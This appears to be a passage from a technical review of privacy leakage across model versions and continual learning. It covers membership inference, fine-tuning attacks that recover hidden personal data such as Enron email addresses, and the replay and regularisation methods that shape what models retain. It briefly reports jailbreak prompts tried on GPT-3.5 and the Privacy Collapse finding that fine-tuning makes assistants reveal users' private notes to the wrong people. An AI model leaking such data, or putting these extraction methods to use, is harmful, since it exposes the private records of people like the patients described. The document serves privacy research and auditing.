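Michel and colleagues audited a linear classifier on Fashion-MNIST, trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8. They trained it in five phases, each on a separate part of the data, and released a version after each phase. Over 1,900 rounds of training, they planted a canary in the fifth phase about half the time. The table gives their results, with lower limits on ε at 98% confidence.

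| Attack | What the auditor compares | AUC | Lower limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, known phase | Weights before and after phase five | 0.623 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood ratio, unknown phase | Weights across all versions | 0.608 | 0.41 |
| Loss difference, known phase | Losses before and after phase five | 0.534 | 0.10 |
| Loss ratio, known phase | Losses before and after phase five | 0.533 | 0.07 |
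| LiRA | Final model only | 0.509 | 0.00 |

Access to the earlier model version clearly helped the attack, but the best lower limit on ε was still only about a sixteenth of the guaranteed value. As in other audits, this gap could mean that leakage was low or that the attack was weak. LiRA's failure isn't evidence of forgetting, because the canary was in the last phase and no training followed it.

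Another part of the audit varied the number of phases from two to ten and planted the canary near the middle. Only the likelihood-ratio attack kept a lower limit above zero as the number of versions grew. Unlike in the theory for averages, timing also mattered, and canaries in later phases gave higher limits. Michel and colleagues attribute this to gradients typically being smaller late in training, which makes a canary stand out more. They don't yet know how to choose the best phase in advance. The constant power they proved for averages is therefore only a guide for trained models.

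Jagielski and colleagues had earlier come closer to the guarantee with their simpler scores, though at much smaller values of ε. When the model trained only on the new images, their lower limits were within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the guaranteed ε, which ranged from 0.12 to 1.09. When it trained on all the data, their audit found no leakage, but they warn that this is not good evidence of safety.

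### Several models from one dataset

An observer can also combine models trained for different tasks on the same records. The hospital might train one network to predict readmission, another to predict length of stay and a third to predict complications. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. An extra model cannot make the best attack worse, since the attacker can ignore it. If the models leak independently, their log-likelihood ratios add, just as they do for a canary that appears in several batches.

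In practice, models trained on the same records tend to memorise some of the same things. If model i leaks with strength wᵢ, and the leakage of models i and j has correlation ρᵢⱼ, Huang and colleagues measure the amplification from combining k models as

α = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ.

Four equally leaky models give α = 4 if their leakage is uncorrelated, but only 1.6 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

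Experiments on photographs of faces followed this pattern. Combining a model that predicted gender with one that predicted nose shape, a quite different feature, raised the attack's AUC by 0.158. Combining it with a hat detector, the model most similar to it, raised the AUC by only 0.017. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the combined attack was right 86.9% of the time, an 18.4% improvement over the best attack on any single model.

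Successive versions of one network perform the same task, so the information they leak is probably highly correlated. If the hospital retrained on all its records every month, each new version might add a little evidence about Anna. If it used her record only in January, and the isolation property held, an observer who had the versions from before and after January would learn nothing more about her from the other versions.

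### Unknown dates and missing versions

The strongest attacks assume that the observer knows when the record was added to the training data. An auditor does, and an outsider may know from a subscription date or a patient's account of an illness. Otherwise the observer has to test every transition between versions and set a stricter threshold for each. With ten transitions, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% means allowing only about 0.1% per transition. In the example with batches of ten, the true-positive rate then falls from 22% to about 6%, which is still above the 3% from the final release alone.

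Real models' outputs also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the record. Fu and colleagues followed one example through 80 versions of a small language model that classified film reviews. They removed the example from the training data at version 36 and restored it at version 70. An attack that looked for the largest change between neighbouring versions placed its return at version 40, because training on other data had changed the model's confidence just as much. An attack that tested each version separately placed the return at version 46.

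Fu and colleagues' own attack detects when an example enters or leaves the training data. The attacker trains a series of imitation models, records how their confidence in known examples changes over time, and trains a second network to recognise the pattern around each arrival or departure. They report that this clearly outperformed the simpler attacks on language and image models. Their result is consistent with the isolation property, which identifies the transition that contains the evidence when the date is known. If the date is unknown, a longer history can help an observer find it.

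Missing versions are a greater obstacle, because the model can forget data between the versions an observer sees. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues continued training a model on new text that included their canary, and then trained it further on other public text. Comparing the original model with the version just after the canary gave a differential score of 3.27, while comparing it with the version after the extra training gave 0.26. An observer making the second comparison still had a copy from before the canary, but the later training had removed most of the difference that the canary made.

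*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) proposes using an early checkpoint as a reference for the final model, by comparing the final model's score on a canary with the checkpoint's scores on similar examples. The early checkpoint has learned general patterns but hasn't memorised individual examples, so it shows roughly how a non-member should score. Developers can save such checkpoints during an audit, but an outsider could use this method only if the developer had released one.

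The hospital's release schedule therefore affects how much a snapshot observer can learn. Monthly releases let the observer isolate January's patients, while a single release each December lets the observer isolate only a whole year's patients. The December schedule also gives the influence of Anna's record eleven months to fade before anyone outside the hospital receives a version trained on it.

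## How later fine-tuning can bring back earlier data

An observer who can fine-tune the hospital's December network may find a trace of Anna's record even when ordinary queries find none. In several experiments, a short round of fine-tuning made language models output personal details that they had stopped producing. The observer doesn't always need a copy of the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models through an online service.

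### Erased, hidden or guessable

A model may stop producing a detail from its training data because later training has erased it, leaving the model as if it had never been trained on that detail. Or the detail may be hidden, so that it still influences the weights but ordinary queries don't bring it out. If the detail later reappears, the model may instead have inferred it from general patterns. An address such as john.smith@enron.com is easy to predict from a name and an employer, even for a model that was never trained on it.

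The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes three ways that models reproduce text. They may recite passages that occurred many times in the training data, reconstruct text from templates, or recollect rare passages that follow no template.

To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter can train two models in the same way, except that only one model's training data includes the target details. The experimenter then trains both on the same unrelated data until the model trained on the targets outputs few of them. The next step is to fine-tune both models on the same examples, none of which contains a target, and query them again.

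Suppose fine-tuning takes the model that saw the targets from 5 correct answers out of 100 to 40. If a model that didn't see them goes from 5 to 38, fine-tuning has mostly taught both models to guess. If that model stays at 5, about 35 of the first model's correct answers depend on its earlier training, so those targets were hidden rather than erased. If neither model improves, the targets may have been erased, but a different test might still find them.

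### Fine-tuning on genuine pairs

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, tested whether fine-tuning models on a few genuine records would make them reveal others from their earlier training. They first trained GPT-2 models on text containing personal details, such as the emails of employees at the energy company Enron. They then trained the models on Wikipedia articles until they had almost entirely stopped giving those details. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on 30 genuine pairs, such as a name and an email address, and asked for other people's details.

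The table shows the share of correct answers from GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, with about 1.6 billion parameters.

| Detail requested | People tested | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, all Enron data | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Email address, outside Enron's own domain | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Place linked to a person in court judgments | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
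| Social security number linked to a username | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The first result probably includes many guesses. Chen and colleagues point out that Enron's work addresses can usually be worked out from the employee's name, so the experiment may overestimate how well the attack works. Fine-tuning also changed the kind of address the model guessed, with nearly 90% of its answers being yahoo.com addresses when all the fine-tuning examples were. In GPT-2 Large, a single genuine pair recovered 15% of the Enron addresses, compared with 32% for 30 pairs.

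The social security numbers are better evidence of hidden information, because nobody can work one out from a username. The number the model got right rose from about one to about 34. The court judgments are harder to interpret, since many of the places are countries and a guess has a fair chance of being right.

Chen and colleagues compared the internal activations of GPT-2 Small at different stages, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. They did not include a GPT-2 model that had the same fine-tuning but had never seen the personal details. After the Wikipedia training, most layers still processed the name–address pairs much as before, and the main change was in the last layer. Fine-tuning on a few of the original pairs brought every layer closer to its original state, even for pairs outside the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on random strings, or on real pairs that the model had never trained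 on, had a smaller effect.

These measurements suggest that training on Wikipedia mostly disrupted how the model turned names into addresses and left much of the rest in place. But the score compares activations over a whole batch of pairs, so it can't show whether any one person's address survived.

Chen and colleagues also tested a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on ten pairs, the model correctly gave 69.9% of 1,000 Enron addresses. Prompts designed to get around its safety training recovered none, even when they included example pairs. Earlier research suggested that GPT-3.5 had trained on the Enron emails, but outsiders couldn't confirm this. Ten examples may also have been enough for the model to infer the company's address format.

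Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 100 pairs, gave an email address almost every time, but none was correct. Chen and colleagues think Llama 2's developers had probably excluded the Enron emails from its training data. If so, its failure suggests that GPT-3.5 was doing more than guessing. But a model that had learned the address format should have guessed some addresses correctly, so the result is hard to interpret.

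### Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) included the comparison that the Janus study lacked, and they fine-tuned without genuine records. They trained six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Qwen3 families on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron data. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 and measured how many of 100 target addresses each model still output.

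Each model then generated possible addresses and was fine-tuned on the 50 to which it assigned the highest probability. Nobody checked whether these addresses were correct. The number of correct targets rose in all six models, by 6 to 21. GPT-2 Medium had the largest gain, from 42 to 63, and GPT-2 Large went from 55 to 72.

Li and colleagues then tested a second GPT-2 Medium model, trained in the same way but without the 100 targets. It gave 13 of them correctly, presumably by guessing from the names, and still gave 13 after they applied the changes that fine-tuning had made to the first model. So guessing explains about 13 of the first model's 63 correct answers, and the other 50 seem to depend on the model having seen the targets. Ordinary queries had already brought out about 29 of those 50, but not the other 21.

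This is good evidence of hidden information, but the control has a weakness. Li and colleagues reused changes that had been fitted to the first model's weights, instead of letting the second model generate its own addresses and train on them. Those changes may have had little effect on a different model, and the second model's score of exactly 13 in every run is consistent with that. A stronger control would repeat the whole procedure on the model that never saw the targets.

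Other tests suggest that the fine-tuning restored a general skill more than particular facts. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with names that appeared neither in the models' email training data nor among the targets, it still improved from 42 to 57 correct answers. None of the 100 correct addresses appeared in its fine-tuning data. Shuffling the queries so that names and addresses no longer matched left the average at 63. But when every query was generic, with no name, the model gave only 41 correct answers. The fine-tuning data apparently had to pair names with addresses, but the pairs didn't have to be correct.

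In a separate test, a GPT-2 Large model gave 29 of 100 addresses correctly as its first answer. When it generated several answers for each person, those answers included about 50 of the correct addresses. An auditor who recorded only the first answer would therefore have underestimated what the model could reveal before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on its own outputs raised its score to 84.

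### Why unrelated examples can help

Li and colleagues give a condition under which training on one set of examples lowers the loss on another. Let L_T be the average loss on the target answers and L_S the average loss on the fine-tuning examples, with gradients g_T and g_S. Fine-tuning takes a step of size η in the direction that lowers L_S. If β limits how quickly the gradient of L_T can change along the way, then

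L_T(after) ≤ L_T(before) − η⟨g_T, g_S⟩ + (βη²/2)‖g_S‖².

The inner product ⟨g_T, g_S⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The loss on the targets is certain to fall if

⟨g_T, g_S⟩ > (βη/2)‖g_S‖².

Suppose a model has three weights. The first affects all name–address pairs, the second affects only the targets, and the third affects only the fine-tuning examples. If g_T is (3, 1, 0) and g_S is (3, 0, 1), the inner product is 9 and ‖g_S‖² is 10. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the loss on the targets falls by at least 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, even though the two sets have no names or addresses in common. Without the shared first weight, the inner product would be zero and the condition would fail.

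A model that never saw the targets can also meet this condition by learning what the addresses usually look like. So the condition explains how unrelated examples can help, but meeting it doesn't prove that a model had hidden information. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the probability of the right word might rise from 0.40 to 0.41 while that of a wrong word rises from 0.35 to 0.45.

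With an earlier version of their method, Li and colleagues measured how closely the gradients aligned in GPT-2 Medium, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The score was 0.81 for genuine pairs, 0.63 for outputs the method selected and 0.03 for outputs chosen at random. But in the main experiment, fine-tuning on randomly chosen outputs raised the number of correct answers from 42 to 53, so alignment at the first step is probably only part of the explanation.

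### Where recovery fails

The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100 for different versions of GPT-2 Medium, before and after fine-tuning on their own outputs.

| Earlier training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the target addresses | 42 | 63 |
| Never saw the target addresses | 13 | 13 |
| Saw names paired with random addresses | 1 | 1 |
| Saw the targets, then had moderate unlearning | 71 | 71 |
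| Saw the targets, then had strong unlearning | 32 | 32 |

For the third row, Li and colleagues paired invented names with addresses made of 12 random characters. A model learned 95 of 100 such addresses but gave only one after training on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning recovered none of the lost ones. The model's own outputs contained no correct addresses, and there was no pattern linking names to addresses for it to relearn.

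A stronger test might still have found the random addresses. In an earlier experiment on addresses outside Enron's domain, fine-tuning on the model's own outputs raised the score only from 46 to 47, but fine-tuning on genuine pairs raised it to 81. An auditor who had tried only the first method would have concluded that almost nothing could be recovered.

The last two rows cover models that Li and colleagues had trained not to output the targets. Fine-tuning recovered almost nothing extra from them. However, the test covered only one model and one unlearning method, and the moderate version still output 71 addresses when prompted directly. Li and colleagues also cite other researchers' work in which fine-tuning did reverse unlearning.

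Recovery also depends on how much the model has forgotten. The Janus models gave almost none of the details before fine-tuning, and afterward they recovered less than 4% of the addresses outside Enron's domain. Li and colleagues' model reached 81 on such addresses after fine-tuning, but it had already reached 46 before. The studies differed in other ways too, but information that ordinary queries can still partly extract is probably easier to restore.

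If these results apply to medical records, this kind of fine-tuning would best recover details that can be predicted from the rest of a record, such as a standard treatment for a common diagnosis. An outsider could often guess those anyway. The unusual course of Anna's influenza is more like a random address, so a model's own outputs would probably do little to bring it back.

### Text that comes back without fine-tuning

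Rare text can also reappear during ordinary training. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, using saved checkpoints of two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They looked at passages that the models had seen early in training and, as far as their search showed, only once. They excluded easily compressed passages, since simple or repetitive text seldom contains anything sensitive.

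At each checkpoint, each model received 32 tokens of a passage and generated a continuation. The error was the number of tokens that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn that continuation into the true next 64 tokens. Some passages needed more than 50 changes at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the following 10,000 steps. The models had apparently recovered this text without seeing it again.

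Duan and colleagues suggest that the passages stayed in the weights and that further training acted on them like random noise. To test this, they made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and kept the continuation closest to the true text. This recovered the passages that were due to reappear, but not those the model had seen and never memorised or hadn't yet seen. Generating 200 continuations from the unchanged model at each of four levels of randomness didn't recover the passages that were due to reappear.

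Picking the best of 200 continuations requires the true text, so this wasn't a practical attack. But the same selection method failed on the other two groups of passages, which is strong evidence that the model at step 10,000 contained information that didn't appear in its outputs.

The evidence that a single exposure was enough is weaker. Two of the published examples are an automated message from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system and a standard website disclaimer. Text like this tends to recur with small variations, which the search for repeats could miss because it counted only matches of at least 30 tokens. The models may therefore have seen similar versions many times.

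Duan and colleagues also report that memorisation showed no overall decline after the first checkpoint they examined, whereas document traces faded steadily in the OLMo 2 experiment. These results may not conflict, because most passages in the Pythia data were never memorised, so their average had little room to decline. The passages that came back were a small group, and Duan and colleagues selected them because they came back.

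An audit of a single checkpoint can miss such passages if it checks only the text the model generates. Duan and colleagues found that the hidden passages had much lower loss than passages the model hadn't memorised, so an auditor could find them by also measuring loss.

### How other people's data can expose a record

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that new training data made earlier personal details easier to extract. The researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron data into Wikipedia text, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They saved the model after every tenth of the training and gave each saved version 25,000 prompts taken from ordinary web pages. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared anywhere in the model's answers.

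Some addresses couldn't be extracted from the model at the first checkpoint after it trained on them, but could be at a later one. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they found. Late in training, addresses became extractable after a delay about three times as often as they did immediately.

Addresses usually became extractable late in training because later text contained parts of the same name. Over five runs, this late extraction affected 177 addresses. The researchers went back to the checkpoint before each one became extractable, removed the later text that overlapped with the address, and repeated the training. Only 10 of the 177 still became extractable. In a smaller test on four addresses, they instead replaced the later data with a different random selection, and the address still became extractable in about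 36% of the runs.

The later text clearly mattered, but it's less clear that the earlier exposure did. A model that has just trained on text mentioning several people called John may generate more addresses beginning with "john", and some may match real addresses by chance. Ruling this out would require testing a model that trained on the later text but never on the matching address. Borkar and colleagues checked only that the original GPT-2 XL didn't already produce the addresses.

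They also measured what happens when a developer adds more people's data and retrains. They fine-tuned ten models from the same starting point, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on those and another 10%, and so on. The model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, compared with 57 for the model trained on half. Addresses in the data from the start also became more exposed. The full model revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the first 10% as the model trained on those alone.

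This pattern held in 41 of 45 comparisons between models. The comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they aren't independent, and the result is less certain than that count suggests. Part of the rise may also occur because a model trained on more addresses probably writes addresses more often in response to any prompt, which gives each one more chances to appear.

Removing data also exposed other data. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned a new model on the rest, and gave it the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the first one hadn't. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance variation between training runs, the researchers trained five more models on the full data. These revealed fewer different addresses than the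 models trained after a deletion.

The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses unusually well, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start. If something similar happened at the hospital, deleting other patients' records and retraining could make Anna's record easier to extract, even though she had made no request and her record hadn't changed.

### Leaks from the prompt

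Fine-tuning can also cause privacy failures that don't involve earlier training data. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studied how models handle private information they have access to while working, such as a user's emails or notes saved from earlier conversations. A well-behaved assistant uses these details when a task requires them and otherwise doesn't reveal them.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on two versions of 3,000 harmless office tasks. In one, the assistant freely used any information it could reach, and in the other it asked for permission first. They tested the models on 493 situations in which the assistant had to judge whether to share something. Accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to its original value when the training data showed the assistant using information freely, but by less than 1.5% when it showed the assistant asking first. Fine-tuning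 on real conversations about emotions or customer problems reduced accuracy by 17% to 24%, while school maths problems had almost no effect.

The models fine-tuned on real conversations still did well on standard tests of safety and general ability, so a developer could easily miss the change. Canaries and membership inference would not detect it either, because they test for traces of training data and these details come from the prompt. If the hospital gave staff an assistant with this problem, the assistant could reveal Anna's notes to the wrong person even if no model had ever been trained on them.

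## What methods against forgetting do to memorised examples

In most of the experiments so far, nobody tried to protect what a model had already learned. A hospital that wants its December network to keep recognising January's influenza cases would use a continual-learning method. Such methods retain information from the old data by keeping the old weights, the old network's answers or some of the records. Their designers wanted to preserve accuracy on whole tasks, so any effect on a single record like Anna's is a side effect.

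### Penalties on important weights

Regularisation methods such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) first calculate how important each weight was to an earlier task, as *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022) explains. EWC then adds a quadratic penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate Fᵢ, the developer measures how steeply the log-probability of the network's answer changes with that weight on each old record, then averages the squares of these slopes.

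This average is larger for weights that encode patterns shared by many records. If January had 1,000 patients, a weight that affects every patient's prediction with a squared gradient of 1 has F = 1. A weight that affects only Anna's prediction, just as strongly, has F = 0.001, so later training can change it almost freely. F is lower still if the network is confident about Anna's prediction. For a prediction with two outcomes, the Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.05 when it is 95% sure. EWC should therefore do little to protect weights that only memorise one record.

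But Anna's record also slightly shifted the weights that all patients share, and EWC can preserve that shift. Take a single weight, and let each month's loss be (h/2)(θ − m)², where m is the value that best fits that month's patients. Anna's record moved January's best value, m₁, by Δ. If February's training had no penalty and ran to the end, the weight would settle at m₂ and the shift would disappear. With the penalty, it settles at

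θ = (h·m₂ + λF·m₁) / (h + λF),

so a share λF/(h + λF) of the shift remains, however long training continues. If λF equals h, that share is one half. If the hospital also adds up the Fisher values from month to month, the December weight is the average of all twelve best values, and 1/12 of Anna's shift is still there. Training on the whole year's records at once would leave exactly the same amount.

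Real networks don't have quadratic losses, and the randomness of later data may still hide a shift of this size. But the calculation suggests that a penalty can make fading much slower than exponential.

### Training on the old network's answers

Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no old records. Before the network learns a new task, the developer runs the new examples through it and saves its answers. The network then trains on the new task with an extra term in the loss:

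L = L_new + α · (difference between the saved answers and the current ones).

In February, the hospital would run the January network on February's patients and penalise the updated network for departing from the January network's predictions. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher".

Anna's record plays no part in February's training, so distillation might filter it out. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. On CIFAR-10, they trained teachers on samples from one set of 30,000 photographs, then trained students only on the teachers' answers to a separate set. They adapted LiRA by training its reference models in the same two stages.

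The attack's average accuracy fell after distillation, but some photographs got almost no protection. For 5% of the photographs, accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points. For 5% of the records in a collection of Texas hospital records, it fell by less than four points.

In one example, training a teacher on a photograph of a red parrot slightly changed its predictions on other reddish images. An attack could use a student's predictions on ten such images, only two of which showed birds, to tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot.

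This is indirect evidence about LwF, which the researchers did not test. Their students started from scratch, whereas LwF continues from the old network's weights, which already contain Anna's trace. They also found that leakage was higher when the student's data resembled the teacher's. In standard tests of LwF each task has new classes, which should reduce this kind of leakage, but it should be higher with hospital data, because one month's patients are much like the next month's.

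The best attack on the February network can't reveal more about Anna than the best attack on the January network, because the February network is computed only from the January network and records unrelated to her. Jagielski and colleagues make the same point about student and teacher models. This limit no longer applies if the hospital trains on her record again.

### How replay concentrates exposure

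Experience replay trains on old records again, often choosing them by reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of a stream even when the stream's length isn't known in advance. If the buffer has 500 slots, the first 500 examples fill it. After that, the nth example replaces a randomly chosen stored example with probability 500/n.

Example i therefore enters the buffer with probability 500/i, and each later arrival j leaves it in place with probability 1 − 1/j. The product of these probabilities is 500/n, so every example has the same chance of being in the buffer after n arrivals. For a stream of 50,000 examples, that chance is 1%.

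In total, about 2,800 examples are expected to enter the buffer at some point (500 + 500 · ln(50,000/500)). The first 500 are certain to enter, and the chance falls to 1% for the last.

If each training step replays 32 examples, a stored example comes back about once every 16 steps. Suppose the network goes through the stream once, with 32 new and 32 replayed examples in each step. An example that arrives at position 5,000 then comes back 2.3 times on average. This average is low because the example has a 90% chance of never entering the buffer. It also has a 1% chance of staying in the buffer until the end of the stream, in which case it comes back about 90 times.

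The contrast is larger when the network makes repeated passes over each task. Kozal and colleagues used the same 32-plus-32 mixture on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of 5,000 photographs, with 50 passes over each task. The network trained on an ordinary photograph 50 times, but one that stayed in a 500-slot buffer for one later task would be replayed about 500 times during that task alone.

Those 500 repeats don't have 500 times the effect of one, because a photograph the network already fits well produces only a small gradient. But whenever other training weakens the network's memory of a stored photograph, the next replay can restore it. The k in the definition of example-level forgetting never gets far above 16.

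Replay also requires the hospital to keep raw records that it would otherwise delete. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, criticises replay because it stores sensitive content and because repeated updates on a few examples cause overfitting.

### Finding out which records the model replayed

The closest thing to a direct privacy test of replay comes from a paper about accuracy, *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*. Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks using ER-ACE, a version of replay with separate losses for new and stored examples. They then tried to work out which photographs from the first task were in the buffer, which they call a buffer guessing game.

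They made small random changes to each photograph and measured how far, on average, the probability of the correct class exceeded that of the most likely wrong class. This score helped identify the stored photographs and, as expected, worked better when the buffer was smaller. In a related test on CIFAR-10, the network's predictions stayed correct in a small region around each stored photograph but deteriorated around the others.

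All the photographs in the game were training data, so the game doesn't measure membership inference in the usual sense. Reservoir sampling chose the stored ones at random, so replay is the likely cause of the difference. The attack used no reference models, and a stronger attack would probably do better. An outsider who learned that Anna's record was in the buffer would also learn that she had been a patient.

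Bonicelli and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty, LiDER, which limits how sharply the network's output can change around stored examples. The penalty made the buffer's contents harder to guess and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by an average of 2.3 percentage points across several replay methods. They still advise against using their approach where privacy is crucial, because it stores the examples unprotected. They ran the game only at the end of training, so their results don't show how the difference developed from task to task.

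### Stored outputs and generated examples

Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores each example with the network's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. When the network trains on the example again, the loss includes the squared distance between the stored logits and the current ones. A version called DER++ also trains on the correct label.

This can keep a network's response to a particular record close to its earlier response. Suppose the hospital stored Anna's record when the network gave her return a probability of 0.95, and the figure has since fallen to 0.40. In log-odds, that is a drop of 3.35, from 2.94 to −0.41, so the penalty is 3.35², or about 11. For a patient whose prediction had only gone from 0.95 to 0.93, the penalty would be about 0.13. The penalty is largest for the records that the network has forgotten most. But if the program stored Anna's output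 early in January's training, before the network had memorised her record, the penalty would pull the prediction back to that weaker response.

In generative replay, the developer trains a second network to imitate the old data and mixes the imitations into later training, so the originals don't have to be stored. *False Memory Formation* used this approach in its experiments for that reason, but it studied deliberate tampering with training data, not privacy. The generator learns from January's records, and if it memorised an unusual one, it could keep feeding copies to the main network. If it learned only the common patterns, Anna's record would not be replayed.

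### Choosing which records to keep

The hospital can also choose what goes into its buffer. Kozal and colleagues compared random selection with selection by how hard each photograph was to learn. Computing memorisation scores during training would take too long, so as a substitute they used the training step from which the network consistently classified each photograph correctly. Networks tend to learn general patterns early and memorise exceptions later. The substitute correlated strongly (0.81) with scores estimated by Feldman and Zhang's method, but much more weakly with scores computed by removing one photograph at a time.

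The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a 500-slot buffer.

| Photographs in the buffer | Basic replay | ER-ACE | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 36.8% | 33.9% |
| Learned earliest | 25.9% | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| In between | 23.6% | 38.7% | 34.8% |
| Learned latest | 17.3% | 33.2% | 28.3% |

With a small buffer, typical photographs were the most useful to store. Storing them is also better for privacy, because typical records are usually harder to detect. The disadvantage of storing hard photographs shrank as the buffer grew, and Kozal and colleagues conclude that a large buffer needs some of them. But reserving a tenth of the space for hard photographs in buffers of 10,000 or 20,000 slots raised accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

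A hospital with a small buffer could therefore leave Anna's record out with little loss of overall accuracy. Its network might get worse at recognising unusual influenza, and the hospital wouldn't see that from overall accuracy alone.

### Frozen networks and adapters

A developer can also freeze old weights instead of protecting them with a penalty. With large models, developers often leave the pretrained network unchanged and train a small adapter for each task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If the adapter has a rank of 8 and the weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

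If the hospital trained a new adapter each month and froze the earlier ones, later training couldn't alter the January adapter. The network's accuracy on January's patients wouldn't fall, and Anna's trace wouldn't fade. The December model would still contain every earlier adapter, so anyone who could query it through the January adapter would be in the same position as a research partner who had saved the January network. If the hospital instead kept training a single adapter all year, training on later patients' data could overwrite Anna's trace.

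*LoRA-Leak* (2025) examines how much adapters memorise in the first place, and warns that they may hold private information despite having so few trained weights. It tests fifteen membership inference attacks on three language models fine-tuned with LoRA, and reports an AUC of 0.775 even with cautious training settings. Attacks that used the original pretrained model as a reference revealed more than those that didn't.

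*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) is more favourable to LoRA, describing it as potentially privacy-preserving compared with other ways of fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, because an adapter can leak less than full fine-tuning and still leak. Training fewer weights does not reliably reduce memorisation, however. *Leaner Training* cites earlier work in which training only a model's output layer led to more memorisation than training the whole model. These studies fine-tuned models on private data but did not then train them on a series of further tasks, so they measure the initial risk but not how quickly the models forget that data.

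Another option is to stop training after the first task. The frozen network converts each record into a list of features, and the hospital stores only the average features of each class. A new patient gets the label of the class with the nearest average. This removes the buffer, but an average of a few records can still identify them if it contains many measurements. In the study of malicious network traffic, each new class had only five training examples, so a single example would make up a fifth of such an average. *How to Combine Differential Privacy and Continual Learning* (2024) develops private versions of the averages and the adapters.

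### What happened to memorised photographs

Kozal and colleagues directly studied how continual learning affects memorised examples. They trained more than 3,500 networks, many of them to estimate memorisation scores. For each set of scores, they used Feldman and Zhang's method with 250 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. They counted a photograph as memorised if its score was above 0.25.

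They then trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes each. After each task, they measured accuracy on the memorised photographs and on test photographs from the same classes, averaging over five runs.

With a 500-example buffer, accuracy on memorised photographs started close to 100% and dropped sharply over the next two tasks. After that, it declined at about the same rate as accuracy on test photographs. When the network could replay everything it had seen, accuracy on memorised photographs fell slowly and stayed high.

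With LwF, the network did worse on memorised photographs than on test photographs from the start. Its accuracy on the memorised photographs then fell considerably when the task changed, though not immediately to zero. Raising the threshold for memorisation to 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 did not change these patterns much.

Kozal and colleagues attribute the poor start under LwF to the method's strong regularisation, which makes exceptions harder to learn. But they also trained the LwF networks for only 10 passes per task instead of 50, at a fifth of the initial learning rate. Networks tend to memorise exceptions late in training, so the shorter schedule could explain part of the result.

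They suggest that the accuracy remaining under LwF is a trace of the memorised data. It could equally be the accuracy a network would reach without training on those photographs. For a photograph with a score of 0.3, for instance, networks that trained on it might classify it correctly 95% of the time, and networks that didn't might do so 65% of the time.

They caution that their offline scores may also fail to identify what a network memorises when it learns one task at a time. When they scored the same ten classes using networks trained on 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes, the scores were lower for networks trained on fewer classes. A photograph that a network has to memorise to tell a hundred classes apart may fit a general pattern when there are only ten.

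A further experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers froze a network at different stages of ordinary sequential training and trained a simple linear classifier on its features, using photographs from the fifth task. The classifier correctly classified many of the highest-scoring photographs, even with features from stages when the network was learning other tasks. If features learned before the fifth task were enough to classify a photograph, the network may not have needed to memorise it. However, the classifier had itself trained on photographs from the fifth task and may have memorised some of them.

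### Why accuracy falls faster while detectability lasts longer

Kozal and colleagues conclude that networks forget memorised examples faster than ordinary ones. In the planted-example experiments on ImageNet, difficult photographs stayed detectable for longer, which seemed to show the opposite. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

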